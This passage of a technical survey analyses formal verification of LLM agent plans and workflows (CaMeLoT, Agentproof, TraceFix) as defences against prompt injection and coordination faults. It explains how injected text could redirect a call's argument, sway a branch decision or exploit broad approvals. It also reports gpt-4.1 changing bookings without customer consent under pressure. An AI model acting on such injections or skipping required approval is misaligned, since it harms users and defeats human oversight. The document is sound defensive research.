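nuXmv then checks the machine against the rules whose tools or facts appear in the plan or in the settings for its domain. A rule that requires an action has to come from the settings, because a plan that wrongly leaves out an action may not mention the tool at all. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into a prompt that contains the rule, a simplified account of the run and general instructions for repair. The privileged model writes a new program, and the cycle repeats until a program passes or the permitted number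 of repairs runs out.

### Bob's message, state by state

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a plan much like the one for Willison's meeting reminder. The agent reads a Slack channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends him a direct message about a meeting at three. The rule is that the recipient must be trusted:

AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)

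The plan has no branches, so the machine has five states in a row:

| State | Call | What the machine records |
|---|---|---|
| INIT | none | no tool has run |
| s₀ | `read_channel_messages` | `messages` is untrusted, because it comes from an outside tool |
| s₁ | `query_ai_assistant` (the quarantined model) | `email` has the level "qllm", the highest among its sources |
| s₂ | `send_direct_message` | the recipient is `email`, so `recipient_tainted` is true; the text of the message is trusted |
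| DONE | none | the plan has ended |

In INIT, s₀, s₁ and DONE, the plan isn't sending anything, so the rule holds. In s₂ it is sending a message and the recipient isn't trusted, so the rule fails, and nuXmv returns the run up to that point. The agent has not yet read the channel, which may contain no attack. The address may well be Bob's, but the check fails because somebody else could have chosen it.

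The privileged model can repair the plan if the agent has a trusted source for Bob's address, such as the user's contact list. If the address appears only in the channel, no plan can both use it and satisfy the rule. At runtime, CaMeL can also compare the actual address with a list of known ones or ask the user to approve it.

The check would also accept a bad repair. Values written into the program count as trusted, so the privileged model could invent an address for Bob and put it directly into the call. The check doesn't distinguish an invented address from one the model copied from the user's request.

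### Agreement with CaMeL on ordinary tasks

The first experiment measured how much of CaMeL's enforcement CaMeLoT can do in advance. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in four simulated settings (Slack, Banking, Travel and Workspace). Many of CaMeL's policies for these settings are easy to translate. For example, the Python function that refuses a new password from an untrusted source becomes AG(call_update_password → password_trusted).

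Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies and partly express one more. The six they could not fully express depend on facts such as who has access to a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT also labels each tool's output as trusted or untrusted. Of the 46 tools without side effects, 24 have labels that fully match CaMeL's, and the rest match partly. The match is weakest in Workspace, where 13 of 14 tools match only partly.

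They then ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks, with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan, and it did the task | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT allowed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL allowed it | 7 |
| The plan failed to do the task under both | 22 |

Excluding the last row, the systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to CaMeL blocking plans for reasons that only appear at runtime. This fits the nine tasks that only CaMeLoT allowed. In the other seven, CaMeLoT blocked a plan that CaMeL allowed. Six of those were in Workspace, where CaMeLoT most often has to treat a value as tainted because it can't tell who wrote it.

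These runs contained no prompt injections, so none of the blocked plans resulted from an attack. An ordinary task can conflict with a taint rule. For example, an agent paying a bill may need the account number printed on the bill, which is an untrusted document.

CaMeLoT checks plans before CaMeL runs them, so in normal use a plan has to pass both. On these figures, CaMeL alone would complete 49 tasks, and the two together would complete 42. Repair might recover some of the difference, but this experiment allowed only one repair attempt, and only when a program used an operation that CaMeLoT doesn't support.

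### Seven rules for a security team

CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, so they aren't suited to rules about the whole plan. The second experiment tested such rules on an agent that does the work of a junior analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. The agent reads an alert and investigates it. It may isolate a host, which means cutting a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for it, given here with shorter names:

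| Rule | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Confirm the host before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirm_called] |
| S2 | Human approval before a strong action | AG((isolate ∨ block_ip ∨ disable_account) → request_approval_called) |
| S3 | Isolation must occur | AF isolate |
| S4 | Every ticket is resolved or escalated | AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| S5 | No isolation directly after scanning attachments | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) |
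| S6 | Open a ticket before isolating, escalating or requesting approval | AG((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) → create_ticket_called) |
| S7 | Don't block an IP address from an untrusted source | AG(block_ip → ¬ip_tainted) |

They also wrote a safe plan of eight calls. It fetches the alert, checks the sender's reputation, scans the attachments, confirms the host, opens a ticket, requests approval from the incident response team, isolates the host and resolves the incident. Then they made seven unsafe versions by hand, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and rejected the seven unsafe ones. A simplified CaMeL, which only tracked taint, caught the violation of S7 and missed the other six.

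In a second part of the evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans from requests. Each of four tests had one request meant to produce a good plan and one meant to produce a bad plan. In one of the bad-plan requests, the user says time is short and tells the agent to skip the approval and isolate the machine. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four tests, and the simplified CaMeL caught none. The published results cover only the bad plans, so they don't show whether CaMeLoT accepted the good ones.

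The test used only eleven bad plans, and the same researchers wrote the rules, the safe plan, the unsafe versions, the requests and the simplified CaMeL. They say they chose rules that CaMeL cannot express and expected it to miss most violations. The experiment shows that the translation and the checker work on plans of this kind, but it does not estimate how many bad plans CaMeLoT would catch in a real security team.

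The comparison also depends on CaMeL's policies having no memory of earlier calls. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime check that adds each proposed call to the record of earlier ones and blocks it if the result would break a rule. Such a check could enforce S2, S5, S6, S7 and the ordering part of S1, because a plan breaks each of these rules by making a specific call. For these rules, checking the plan in advance finds the problem before the earlier calls have had any effect. S3 and S4 benefit more from advance checking, because a plan breaks them by leaving out a required action, so there is no single call to block.

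### Requesting approval and getting it

S2 is meant to require human approval, but its formula requires only that the plan has called the tool that requests it. The safe plan makes that call, ignores the answer and isolates the host. If the team refuses, the host goes offline anyway, and S2 still holds. The plan would be safe in practice if the approval tool waited for an answer and stopped the program after a refusal, but the model doesn't include how the tool works.

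A more careful plan would read the team's answer, then isolate the host if it is yes and escalate the case if it is no. This plan satisfies S2 but breaks S3, because it does not isolate the host when the team refuses. The seven rules therefore reject this plan, even though they accept one that ignores the answer. S3 makes sense only if the user has ordered an isolation that nobody may refuse. It also conflicts with the scenario, in which the agent may conclude that an alert is false.

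S2 also doesn't tie the approval to a particular action. After one request, the approval fact stays true for the rest of the plan and covers any number of isolated hosts, blocked addresses and disabled accounts. Dongol gives the example of an agent that sends email replies once its user, Alice, has approved them. If her approval covers the next email whatever it contains, an injected instruction can make the agent send out her private data before the planned reply. If she instead approves the exact message, an injected call can send only that message.

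In CaMeL an injection can change a call's argument, though it can't add a call. Suppose the safe plan is changed so that it still requests approval but isolates a host whose name the quarantined model extracted from the alert. The changed plan passes all seven rules, because S7, the only rule about taint, covers only IP addresses. An attacker who can put text into the alert could then choose which machine goes offline. Adding the rule AG(isolate → ¬hostname_tainted) would stop this. The original safe plan isolates the host name that `confirm_host` returns, so it would pass the new rule only if the settings count that tool as trusted.

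He and colleagues write rules that connect a check to the action it permits. In an airline example, the agent may cancel a reservation only if none of its flights has been flown. Their formula requires, for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ to the tool that checks this, with

c′.reservation = c.reservation and c′.result = true

An approval rule in this form would require an earlier request about the same host and a yes answer to that request. Verifying the rule in advance requires keeping the program's branch conditions, because the condition on the branch that isolates the host is the only evidence that the answer was yes. He and colleagues keep these conditions and use Dafny, an automated program verifier, instead of a model checker with a finite list of facts.

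S1 has a different problem, which comes from the strong until. A[¬isolate U confirm_called] requires every run to confirm a host at some point, even if it never isolates one. An agent that reads an alert, recognises a false alarm and closes the case has done nothing wrong, but S1 rejects its plan. The form that S2 and S6 use would express the intended rule:

AG(isolate → confirm_called)

This means the same as S1 with a weak until, because confirm_called stays true once it is true.

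S4 and S5 are weaker than their descriptions. A plan that opens two tickets and then resolves only one satisfies S4, because the formula doesn't record which ticket the plan resolves. S5 holds if any state comes between the scan and the isolation. An assignment has its own state, so a line of arithmetic between the two calls would satisfy it.

### Loops that never end

One of the general rules in CaMeLoT, AF(done), requires every run of the plan to finish. It fails for any plan with a loop, even if the real program goes through a list of three alerts and stops. After each pass, the machine can either leave the loop or start another pass, with no limit on the number of passes, so one of its possible runs never reaches "done".

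The same false alarm affects S3 and S4. If a plan opens a ticket, loops over some log entries and then resolves the ticket, the machine has a run that reads log entries forever, so S4 fails. The privileged model would then get a repair prompt for a run that can't happen.

The usual remedy is a fairness constraint, as with the refund that the agent retried until it worked. According to the manual page NuSMV's *FAIRNESS declarations*, the user can name a condition that must be true infinitely often, and the checker then applies "on all runs" and "on some run" only to runs that meet it. Here the condition could be that the program is outside every loop, which excludes only runs that stay in a loop forever. The assumption is well justified for CaMeL's restricted Python if every loop goes through a finite list.

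Nikolaou and colleagues describe no fairness constraint. They mention "bounded or abstracted" loops, and a loop with a fixed maximum number of passes would also satisfy AF(done), but the generated model, as they describe it, has only a free choice between another pass and leaving the loop. Their safe plan has no loop, so it doesn't test whether a plan with a loop can satisfy AF(done). An endless loop can't by itself break the rules copied from CaMeL in the first experiment, because those rules forbid calls with the wrong arguments.

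Fairness wouldn't remove every false alarm about loops. If a plan isolates each host in a fixed list of two, the machine can still leave the loop before the first pass, so S3 fails because of a run that isolates no hosts.

### Branches without their conditions

CaMeLoT also drops the conditions of `if` statements and lets the machine take either side. Suppose a plan confirms the host if an alert is serious, collects some evidence, and then isolates the host if the alert is serious. The real program either confirms and isolates or does neither. The machine treats the two tests as unrelated, so it also has a run that isolates a host without confirming it, and the check rejects a correct plan. The privileged model could fix this in a repair by putting both calls under a single `if`.

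The extra runs do more damage to rules that require only that some run reach a goal. CaMeLoT can derive rules from a user's request, and one published example comes from a user who asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. The rule is that changing the password must remain possible after the agent has read the transactions:

AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF call_update_password)

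A program that would change the password only under a condition that is never true satisfies this rule in the model, although it never changes the password. A program with the condition reversed, which changes the password only if nothing looks suspicious, also satisfies it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents its method for formulas that quantify only over all runs. For these formulas, extra runs in the model can cause false alarms but not false passes.

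Leaving out the conditions also hides one way an attacker can influence the agent. A plan might have the quarantined model classify an alert, then close the case if it is a false alarm and isolate the host otherwise. A hidden instruction in the alert could make that model classify the alert as a false alarm. The arguments to both calls can all be trusted, so no taint rule about arguments fails. The model being checked doesn't record the condition, so no CTL rule can forbid an untrusted value from determining which branch the agent takes.

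Besides adding runs, the machine leaves some out, because each tool call leads to exactly one next state, as in Bob's plan, with no branch for failure. BPEL translators got such branches from the faults that a WSDL file declares. Suppose the agent opens a ticket, the approval tool raises an error and the program stops. The ticket stays open, although the plan satisfied S4. If CaMeL then generates a new program that doesn't open a ticket, that program also satisfies S4, because the rule applies only to plans that open one. And if `isolate_host` returns an error message and the program carries on, the safe plan resolves the incident with the host still connected. S3 holds in that run because its formula covers the call to the tool, not whether the host was isolated. Nikolaou and colleagues treat tools as black boxes and leave to future work any conditions on what a tool does.

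### The cost of a false alarm

Nikolaou and colleagues accept false alarms because they expect them to cause little extra work. A false alarm often takes a single round of repair, and they expect model checking to use far fewer resources than running the plan. If a plan really breaks a rule, the model has to write a new one whether the violation is found before or during the run, but finding it beforehand saves all the tool calls and model calls that would have led up to the violation. In one of their examples, the plan is a long investigation that ends in isolating a host, with no approval step. If the rule were checked only at runtime, the agent would do all the work before finding that it can't finish.

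The first experiment gives this argument some support. CaMeLoT blocked 17 plans that CaMeL also blocked, each time avoiding a run that would have stopped partway. It also blocked seven plans that CaMeL allowed. If a needless block only requires one more attempt at the plan, the tradeoff is worthwhile, particularly when the avoided calls include some that the agent can't undo.

Nikolaou and colleagues don't report running times, token counts, how many repairs succeed or how many rounds they take. How hard an alarm is to resolve depends on its cause. A plan with two separate `if` statements is easy to rewrite. If a false alarm comes from an endless loop that exists only in the formal model, the privileged model may have to remove a loop that the task needs. If the task depends on a value from an untrusted source, no correct rewrite will pass, and the agent can't complete the task.

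CaMeLoT compares its repair cycle to the method of Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, which handles false alarms differently. Their method checks whether a counterexample can happen in the real system. If it can't, the method makes the model more precise and leaves the system unchanged. CaMeLoT keeps the model and changes the plan, so a false alarm makes the privileged language model rewrite a correct plan.

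## Agent workflow graphs drawn by developers (Agentproof)

CaMeLoT has to check a new program for every request, because the model writes one each time. Many developers instead define the agent's workflow in advance as a graph and let the language model work inside it. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a pause for human approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. The model's output may determine which edge the agent takes, but the agent can't take an edge that the developer left out. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts these graphs from developers' code and checks them before deployment.

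One check covers every request until someone changes the graph. A developer deals with a false alarm once, instead of a model having to rewrite its plan while a user waits. The result is less specific, though, because a graph for all requests mostly shows which kinds of step can follow one another, while a CaMeL program contains the calls for one request, with their arguments.

Agentproof supports four frameworks for building agents. In LangGraph, developers add nodes and edges directly. CrewAI takes a list of tasks and a setting that determines whether they run in sequence or under a manager. In AutoGen, agents take turns in a group chat, and the speaking order determines the graph. Google's ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and loop containers. Agentproof converts workflows from all four frameworks into one kind of graph, with each node and edge labeled by type.

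In Xavier and colleagues' main example, an agent classifies each email, and a router (a node that picks a branch) passes it to a handler for urgent or normal mail. The developer adds a step called `draft_response` after the normal handler but forgets the edge from it to the step that sends the reply. The agent then drafts replies to normal emails without sending them and shows no error message, so a tester who tries only urgent emails won't notice.

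### Soundness of workflow nets

Researchers were looking for such mistakes in business processes long before LLM agents. In the late 1990s Wil van der Aalst introduced workflow nets, which are Petri nets with one start place and one end place. A token in the start place represents a new case, such as a customer's complaint. A step can happen when each of its input places holds a token, and it then moves the case on by putting a token in each of its output places. A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions, which van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues (2011), in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, give as follows:

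- Option to complete: from every state a case can reach, it can still get to the state with a token in the end place and nowhere else.
- Proper completion: when a token reaches the end place, all other places are empty.
- No dead transitions: every step can happen in some run.

The first condition has the same form as the CTL formula AG EF restart. All three conditions apply to any workflow, so a tool can check them without information about the particular business.

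In their example, a company registers a complaint and then starts two parallel branches. One sends the customer a questionnaire and processes the answer, unless time runs out. The other handles the complaint and repeats the work if a check fails. The company archives the case once both branches have finished. If archiving could start when only one branch had finished, the case could reach its end with the other branch still running, which violates proper completion. If registration started only one branch but archiving still waited for both, the case would get stuck.

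*The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* proves that checking soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. If a step can also cancel work by emptying a place, no algorithm can decide soundness for every net. *Bounded Loops* (2026) encounters this problem in agent graphs whose repair steps restore a budget already used, and proves only that the graph stops.

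### Agentproof's six structural checks

Agentproof's checks use ordinary graph searches, and Xavier and colleagues give their running time as proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

| Check | Condition | Closest soundness condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The entry leads to every exit | No dead transitions, but for exits only |
| Reverse reachability | Every node that the entry leads to also leads to an exit | Option to complete |
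| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | Option to complete |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router has the label "conditional" | None |
| Human gate | The graph contains a human node | None |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node lists its tools | None |

In the email graph, `draft_response` fails the dead-end check, and Agentproof returns the path from the start through the router and the normal handler to the draft. Both `draft_response` and the normal handler, whose only edge leads to `draft_response`, also fail the reverse reachability check. This check also finds loops with no exit, such as a group of brainstorming agents that take turns forever, which the dead-end check misses because every agent has a successor.

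Agentproof's six checks only partly cover the condition on dead transitions. If the developer adds an `escalate` step that has an edge to the exit but no incoming edge, the graph still passes all six, although the agent can never escalate an email.

The human-gate check is also weak. An example on *Agentproof*'s page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, fetches data, has a person review it and writes it to a database. If a developer added an edge straight from the fetch to the database, the graph would still pass because it contains a human node. An optional stricter check would find the added edge, because it removes all human nodes and tests whether the entry still leads to a sensitive tool. But it would accept a graph that writes to the database whether the reviewer says yes or no, much as CaMeLoT's approval rule accepts a plan that ignores the answer.

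### Parallel branches

Agentproof has no counterpart to proper completion. Xavier and colleagues define a run as a single path through the graph, so two steps are never in progress at once. The graph has a label for parallel edges, but it doesn't record whether a node waits for all the branches that lead into it.

Suppose a router sends a question either to a web search or to a database, and both lead to a merge step that waits for two results. Only one arrives, so the agent hangs. Yet both paths lead through the merge step to the exit, and all six checks pass. In a workflow net, the merge step would need two tokens and get one, so the net would violate the option to complete.

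The opposite mistake occurs when a step should wait for several parallel branches but instead runs each time one arrives. Chen, Li and colleagues found this mistake in two open-source LangGraph projects (*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, 2026), and the maintainers have since fixed it. Their tool, APSIS, searches for known types of fault, including joins whose incoming branches can never all arrive.

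### Combining the graph with a temporal rule

Agentproof can also check rules that a developer writes for a particular agent. As model checkers do for LTL, it turns each rule into an automaton, then searches pairs of a node and an automaton state. The search starts from the entry node and the automaton's initial state, follows every edge, and updates the automaton at each new node. If it reaches a pair whose automaton state is "violated", the path to that pair is the counterexample. The email graph has eight nodes, so a three-state automaton gives at most 24 pairs.

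Take the rule that the agent must send every reply it drafts, and assume that drafting and sending are both tool calls:

`tool:draft_response -> F tool:send`

The automaton starts in the state "idle". A draft moves it to "waiting", and sending moves it back. A second draft in the "waiting" state moves it to "violated". On the faulty path, the automaton stays in "idle" until `draft_response` moves it to "waiting". The search stops there because the node has no outgoing edge. It has found no violation, so the rule passes on a graph that never sends the reply.

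The automaton forbids only a second draft before a send, so in this example only the structural checks find the missing edge. The LTLf formula G(draft → F send) would fail on this run because the run ends with nothing sent. If the developer now adds the missing edge and a step that can return a draft for rewriting, the search finds a path with two drafts in a row and reports a violation, although rewriting a draft is harmless. Counting any run that ends in "waiting" as a violation would catch the dead end, but rewriting would still cause a false alarm.

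The same problem affects one of Xavier and colleagues' rules, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which is meant to require approval for deploying software. A graph that deploys once and never requests approval passes. Even with the stricter reading, the rule would allow approval after deployment. None of the rule language's seven forms directly expresses "no deployment before approval". The stricter human-gate check can enforce that order if a human node gives the approval.

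Xavier and colleagues prove that the search finds every violation in runs that follow a single path, but it can miss violations when branches run in parallel. Suppose a rule forbids two drafts in a row, and two parallel branches each draft an email before a shared sending step. The real run can contain two consecutive drafts, but the search misses this because each path contains only one. The search can also raise false alarms because, like CaMeLoT, it ignores the conditions on branches. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often these false alarms occur.

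### Extracting the graph from code

Writing the email graph by hand in SPIN's language takes about 60 lines, according to Xavier and colleagues. Agentproof doesn't require this translation, but its results depend on how accurately it extracts the graph. It found every node and edge in 27 test cases. Those tests used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks' objects, so they don't show how well extraction works on the variety of code that developers write.

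Agentproof has a known weakness in identifying human steps. For LangGraph, it looks for "human" in a node's name, so it would label a step called `manager_approval` as a model call and raise a false alarm. It would presumably count a step called `humanize_reply`, in which a model makes the text sound friendlier, as human review. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for the points where a run pauses.

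### Error rates in test workflows and in real processes

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five (28%) had a structural defect: two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had mislabelled router edges, and one had a tool node with no tools listed. Ten (56%) received a warning for having no human node. One of these warnings was a false alarm because the task carried little risk, and others were debatable. The reported precision of 0.75 excludes the debatable cases, which implies that only three of the ten were clear violations.

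Xavier and colleagues inserted the defects to test whether the tool would find them, so these percentages don't measure how common such defects are in practice. They also wrote the 15 temporal rules, so it is not surprising that all 15 fit their rule language. Their comparison with 180 random runs is more useful. The search found every violation of the forbidden-tool and "must follow" rules that appeared in the runs, plus one that did not. Speed is not an obstacle, since the structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

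Studies have measured error rates in real business process models. *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model* (Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues, 2008) examined the SAP reference model, a collection of about 600 process diagrams for SAP's business software. It translated the diagrams into a form that a Petri-net tool could check and found that at least 5.6% had obvious flaws such as deadlocks. Many of these flaws came from a mismatch between a split and the join that followed it, as in the merge example above. *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics* (Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst, 2007) used a more precise analysis on more than 2,000 models from various sources. Van der Aalst and colleagues report that it found errors in at least 10% of all the models and in 20.9% of the SAP models. The SAP figure is nearly four times the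 one from the less precise check, so a low error rate can simply mean that a tool misses many errors.

Full soundness checks can also be fast on real models, even though they are slow in the worst case. In *Instantaneous Soundness Checking of Industrial Business Process Models*, Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2009) checked 735 models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields with three techniques. The journal version, *Analysis on Demand*, reports a few milliseconds per model. Agentproof could therefore probably check parallel branches properly and still be fast, if its extractors recorded how each join works.

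The best evidence on agent workflows comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected 783 workflow bugs from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks. Only about a quarter were visible in the graph's nodes and edges alone, and the rest depended on how the steps behave. In an example from an NVIDIA toolkit, several parallel steps write summaries to the same field, and nothing specifies how to merge them, so one summary can overwrite another.

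Chen and colleagues then tested APSIS on 135 of the buggy workflows, all of which had passed the frameworks' own validators. APSIS found half of the bugs with structural patterns alone and 84% when it also used information about how steps behave. It also found 36 new bugs in 21 open-source repositories, and the maintainers fixed or confirmed them all. Actively maintained projects therefore contain such defects, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many workflows they checked, so the error rate is unknown.

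### Nodes in which the model chooses the tools

A graph is most informative when each node does one thing, but often a node contains a model that can call any of several tools, in any order and any number of times. The checker treats such a node as a single step with a list of tools. An agent made of one such node has the graph entry → agent → exit, which passes the checks for exits and dead ends but contains no information about the order of the agent's tool calls.

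Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) face the same limit in *AGENTFLOW*. Their tool extracts dependency graphs from agent programs, and they ran it on 5,399 of them. In their example, a research agent can search the web or hand over to a second agent that can send email. The code shows that an email is possible, but the model's output at runtime determines whether one is sent. Their graph therefore over-approximates what the agents do.

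Agentproof treats every tool on a node's list as called when a run reaches the node. This is safe for a rule that forbids a tool, because the rule fails if the tool is on the list, but it isn't safe for a rule that requires a call. For example, if one node offers both `draft_email` and `human_review`, the rule that a review must follow each draft passes even if the model only ever writes drafts.

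The graph can also change after the check, because some frameworks let a running program add agents or alter the permitted moves. The earlier result doesn't cover the new graph. The developer can forbid such changes or have the program check each new graph before continuing, which Xavier and colleagues leave to future work. As with CaMeL's regenerated programs, some tools may already have run by the time a new graph is checked.

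## Several agents working at once, checked with TLA+ (TraceFix)

Agentproof follows one path through a workflow at a time. When several agents work at once, their steps can happen in many orders, and some orders fail even though every agent does its own job correctly. In *Position* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues describe two coding agents that share a set of files. The first reads a file of common functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, the second renames that function, so the first agent's code doesn't work. Ordinary programs have such conflicts too, but a language model may spend seconds or minutes between reading and writing, which gives other agents much more time to change what it read.

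The usual remedy is a lock, which lets one agent use a resource while the others wait. Locks can lead to deadlock, in which agents wait for each other and none can continue. The textbook example is the dining philosophers, who sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if they all pick up their left fork at the same moment, they all wait forever for the right one.

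*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models, all since superseded, play the dining philosophers. With five philosophers acting simultaneously, 25% of runs deadlocked with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 13% when they moved at random. The benchmark counts a deadlock whenever every fork is taken and nobody holds two, which is a loose definition because a philosopher could still put a fork down. When the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs.

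That prompt worked because the rule for this problem was already known. For a new task, somebody has to invent the rules. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write them for the whole team of agents, and uses a model checker to find mistakes in them before the agents start.

### From a task description to a protocol

TraceFix starts from a natural-language description of the participants, their shared resources and their tools. Claude Opus 4.6 then works out, in two stages, who should lock what and who should wait for whom, since the description doesn't specify this.

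It first writes a topology, which lists the agents, the shared resources and the channels. A resource is either a lock or a counter, such as the number of biological samples left. A channel is a queue from one agent to another, with a list of the messages it may carry. A program checks the topology for simple errors, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.

Claude then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language by Leslie Lamport that looks like pseudocode. In these steps, agents send and receive messages and acquire and release locks. Sending always succeeds, while receiving waits until a message arrives. If an agent must use its judgement, the code lists the possible outcomes with `either` and `or`. For example, a reviewer may either accept a draft or ask for changes.

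A translator turns the PlusCal code into TLA+, Lamport's language for describing a system as states and steps. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then searches every reachable state. A state records each agent's position in its code, the contents of every queue and the holder of every lock. TLC tries every order in which the agents could act and every outcome of each `either`, and checks four main rules:

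- Two agents never hold the same lock.
- Until all the agents have finished, at least one of them can take a step.
- No agent finishes while holding a lock.
- Once all the agents have finished, every channel is empty.

If a rule fails, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the PlusCal code, and TLC checks the new version. The model includes only how the agents coordinate, so passing the check doesn't show that they do their work well.

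### A survey paper that never gets finished

In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a subtopic, a data analyst makes the figures, a reviewer assesses the sections, and an editor assembles the paper. They share six locks and 17 channels. A researcher sends `data_ready` to the analyst, waits for `figures_done`, then submits the section to the reviewer, who replies `accept` or `revise`.

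In Claude's first version, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a deadlock and returned a run of 97 steps, which comes down to this:

1. The analyst answers the four researchers' requests and finishes.
2. The reviewer reads researcher D's section and replies `revise`.
3. Researcher D sends `data_ready` again and waits for `figures_done`. The analyst has finished, so the message stays in the queue.
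4. The reviewer waits for D's new version, and the editor waits for the reviewer to approve the last section.

The same protocol ends normally if the reviewer accepts every section on the first reading. Tests in which the reviewer always did so would miss the fault, but TLC checks both possible verdicts.

The first repair put the analyst in a loop that takes requests from any researcher in any order. The analyst now keeps a flag for each researcher and stops when all four are done, because no fixed number of requests is enough when the number of revisions is unknown. The reviewer had a similar fault. It counted approvals and could stop too early, so a second repair gave it flags too, and a `review_done` message that signals when to set them. TLC then explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

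### How often the first version failed

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. The first version passed in 30 tasks (62.5%), and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. On the first attempt, 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed, compared with only four of the 16 hard ones.

Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In six of these, as in the analyst's deadlock, a central agent stopped while others still needed it. In seven more, an agent committed to waiting on one channel before it was clear which message would arrive. One repair dealt with messages left in a channel. The remaining eight followed syntax errors or searches that took too long, so not every failed attempt was a coordination mistake.

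All nine tasks that used only locks passed immediately, including one with seven dining philosophers. Claude had the agents take locks in alphabetical order, so an agent holding one lock could only wait for a lock later in the alphabet. This makes a circle of waiting agents impossible, because at least one agent in the circle would have to wait for a lock earlier than the one it held. The mistakes came from messages combined with retries and branches, for which there is no equally simple rule.

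Designing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. A run by a team of agents using the finished protocol took 93 seconds and cost $0.19. A single agent, which needed no coordination, took about 304 seconds on the same tasks and cost $0.10.

### Results when the agents run

At runtime, each agent receives its own PlusCal code in its system prompt, along with a list of its channels and locks. The software implements the locks, so two agents can't hold the same one at once. A monitor also rejects any message with the wrong label and any operation by an agent on a channel or lock that the topology doesn't give it.

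Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others. They ran each of the 48 tasks three times for every combination of arrangement, model (two were tested) and number of injected faults (zero, one or two), for a total of 3,456 runs. These are the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per row. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
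|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, without the monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A chat room and no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share fell by about 15 points in the two arrangements with a monitor or mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues attribute this difference to the verified protocol. But the agents in the second row also had prompts based on that protocol, so the difference between the first two rows shows the effect of the monitor, not of the model checking.

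The evidence for model checking itself comes from a smaller, paired comparison. For 15 tasks, the agents ran both a version that had passed TLC and one that had failed, always with the monitor. Over 270 runs, deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% with the failed versions to 14.1% with the verified ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The gap was widest with injected faults, which force agents to retry, and most of the mistakes were in the retries.

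A fault can also do harm without causing a deadlock. In one failed version, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the agent that builds and tests the code could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. The reviewer in that version also stopped after three approvals. None of the version's nine runs deadlocked, but with two injected faults the agents met only 71% of their objectives. They met all of their objectives with the repaired version.

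### Why verified protocols still deadlocked

The verified versions had no deadlocks in the model, yet 14.1% of their runs got stuck. Some may have been livelocks, which TLC did not check for and the published figures don't separate from deadlocks. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in the main experiment to agents taking their steps in the wrong order.

An agent receives its verified steps only as text in a prompt, and the language model may not follow them. The monitor doesn't track the agent's position in the code, so it would, for instance, let an agent take two permitted locks in the wrong order. It also can't intervene when an agent omits a step. If the data analyst decides after the fourth request that its work is finished, it makes no forbidden call, and the original deadlock occurs again.

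Xia and colleagues suggest adding a program counter for each agent, so that the monitor can track which step comes next. A test on single agents suggests this would help. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) gave an airline agent the tools that change bookings only after the customer had said "yes". When customers pressed it to hurry, gpt-4.1 made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with the rule only in the prompt, and in none with the tools withheld. Even if a program counter blocked wrong steps, the agent could still fail to take the right one.

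BPEL doesn't have this gap. A BPEL engine executes the same file that Fu and colleagues translated into a model for SPIN, and it has no discretion to skip a step or stop early. The model can still be wrong about the partner services, or the translation may contain an error, but the engine follows the order of steps that the checker examined.

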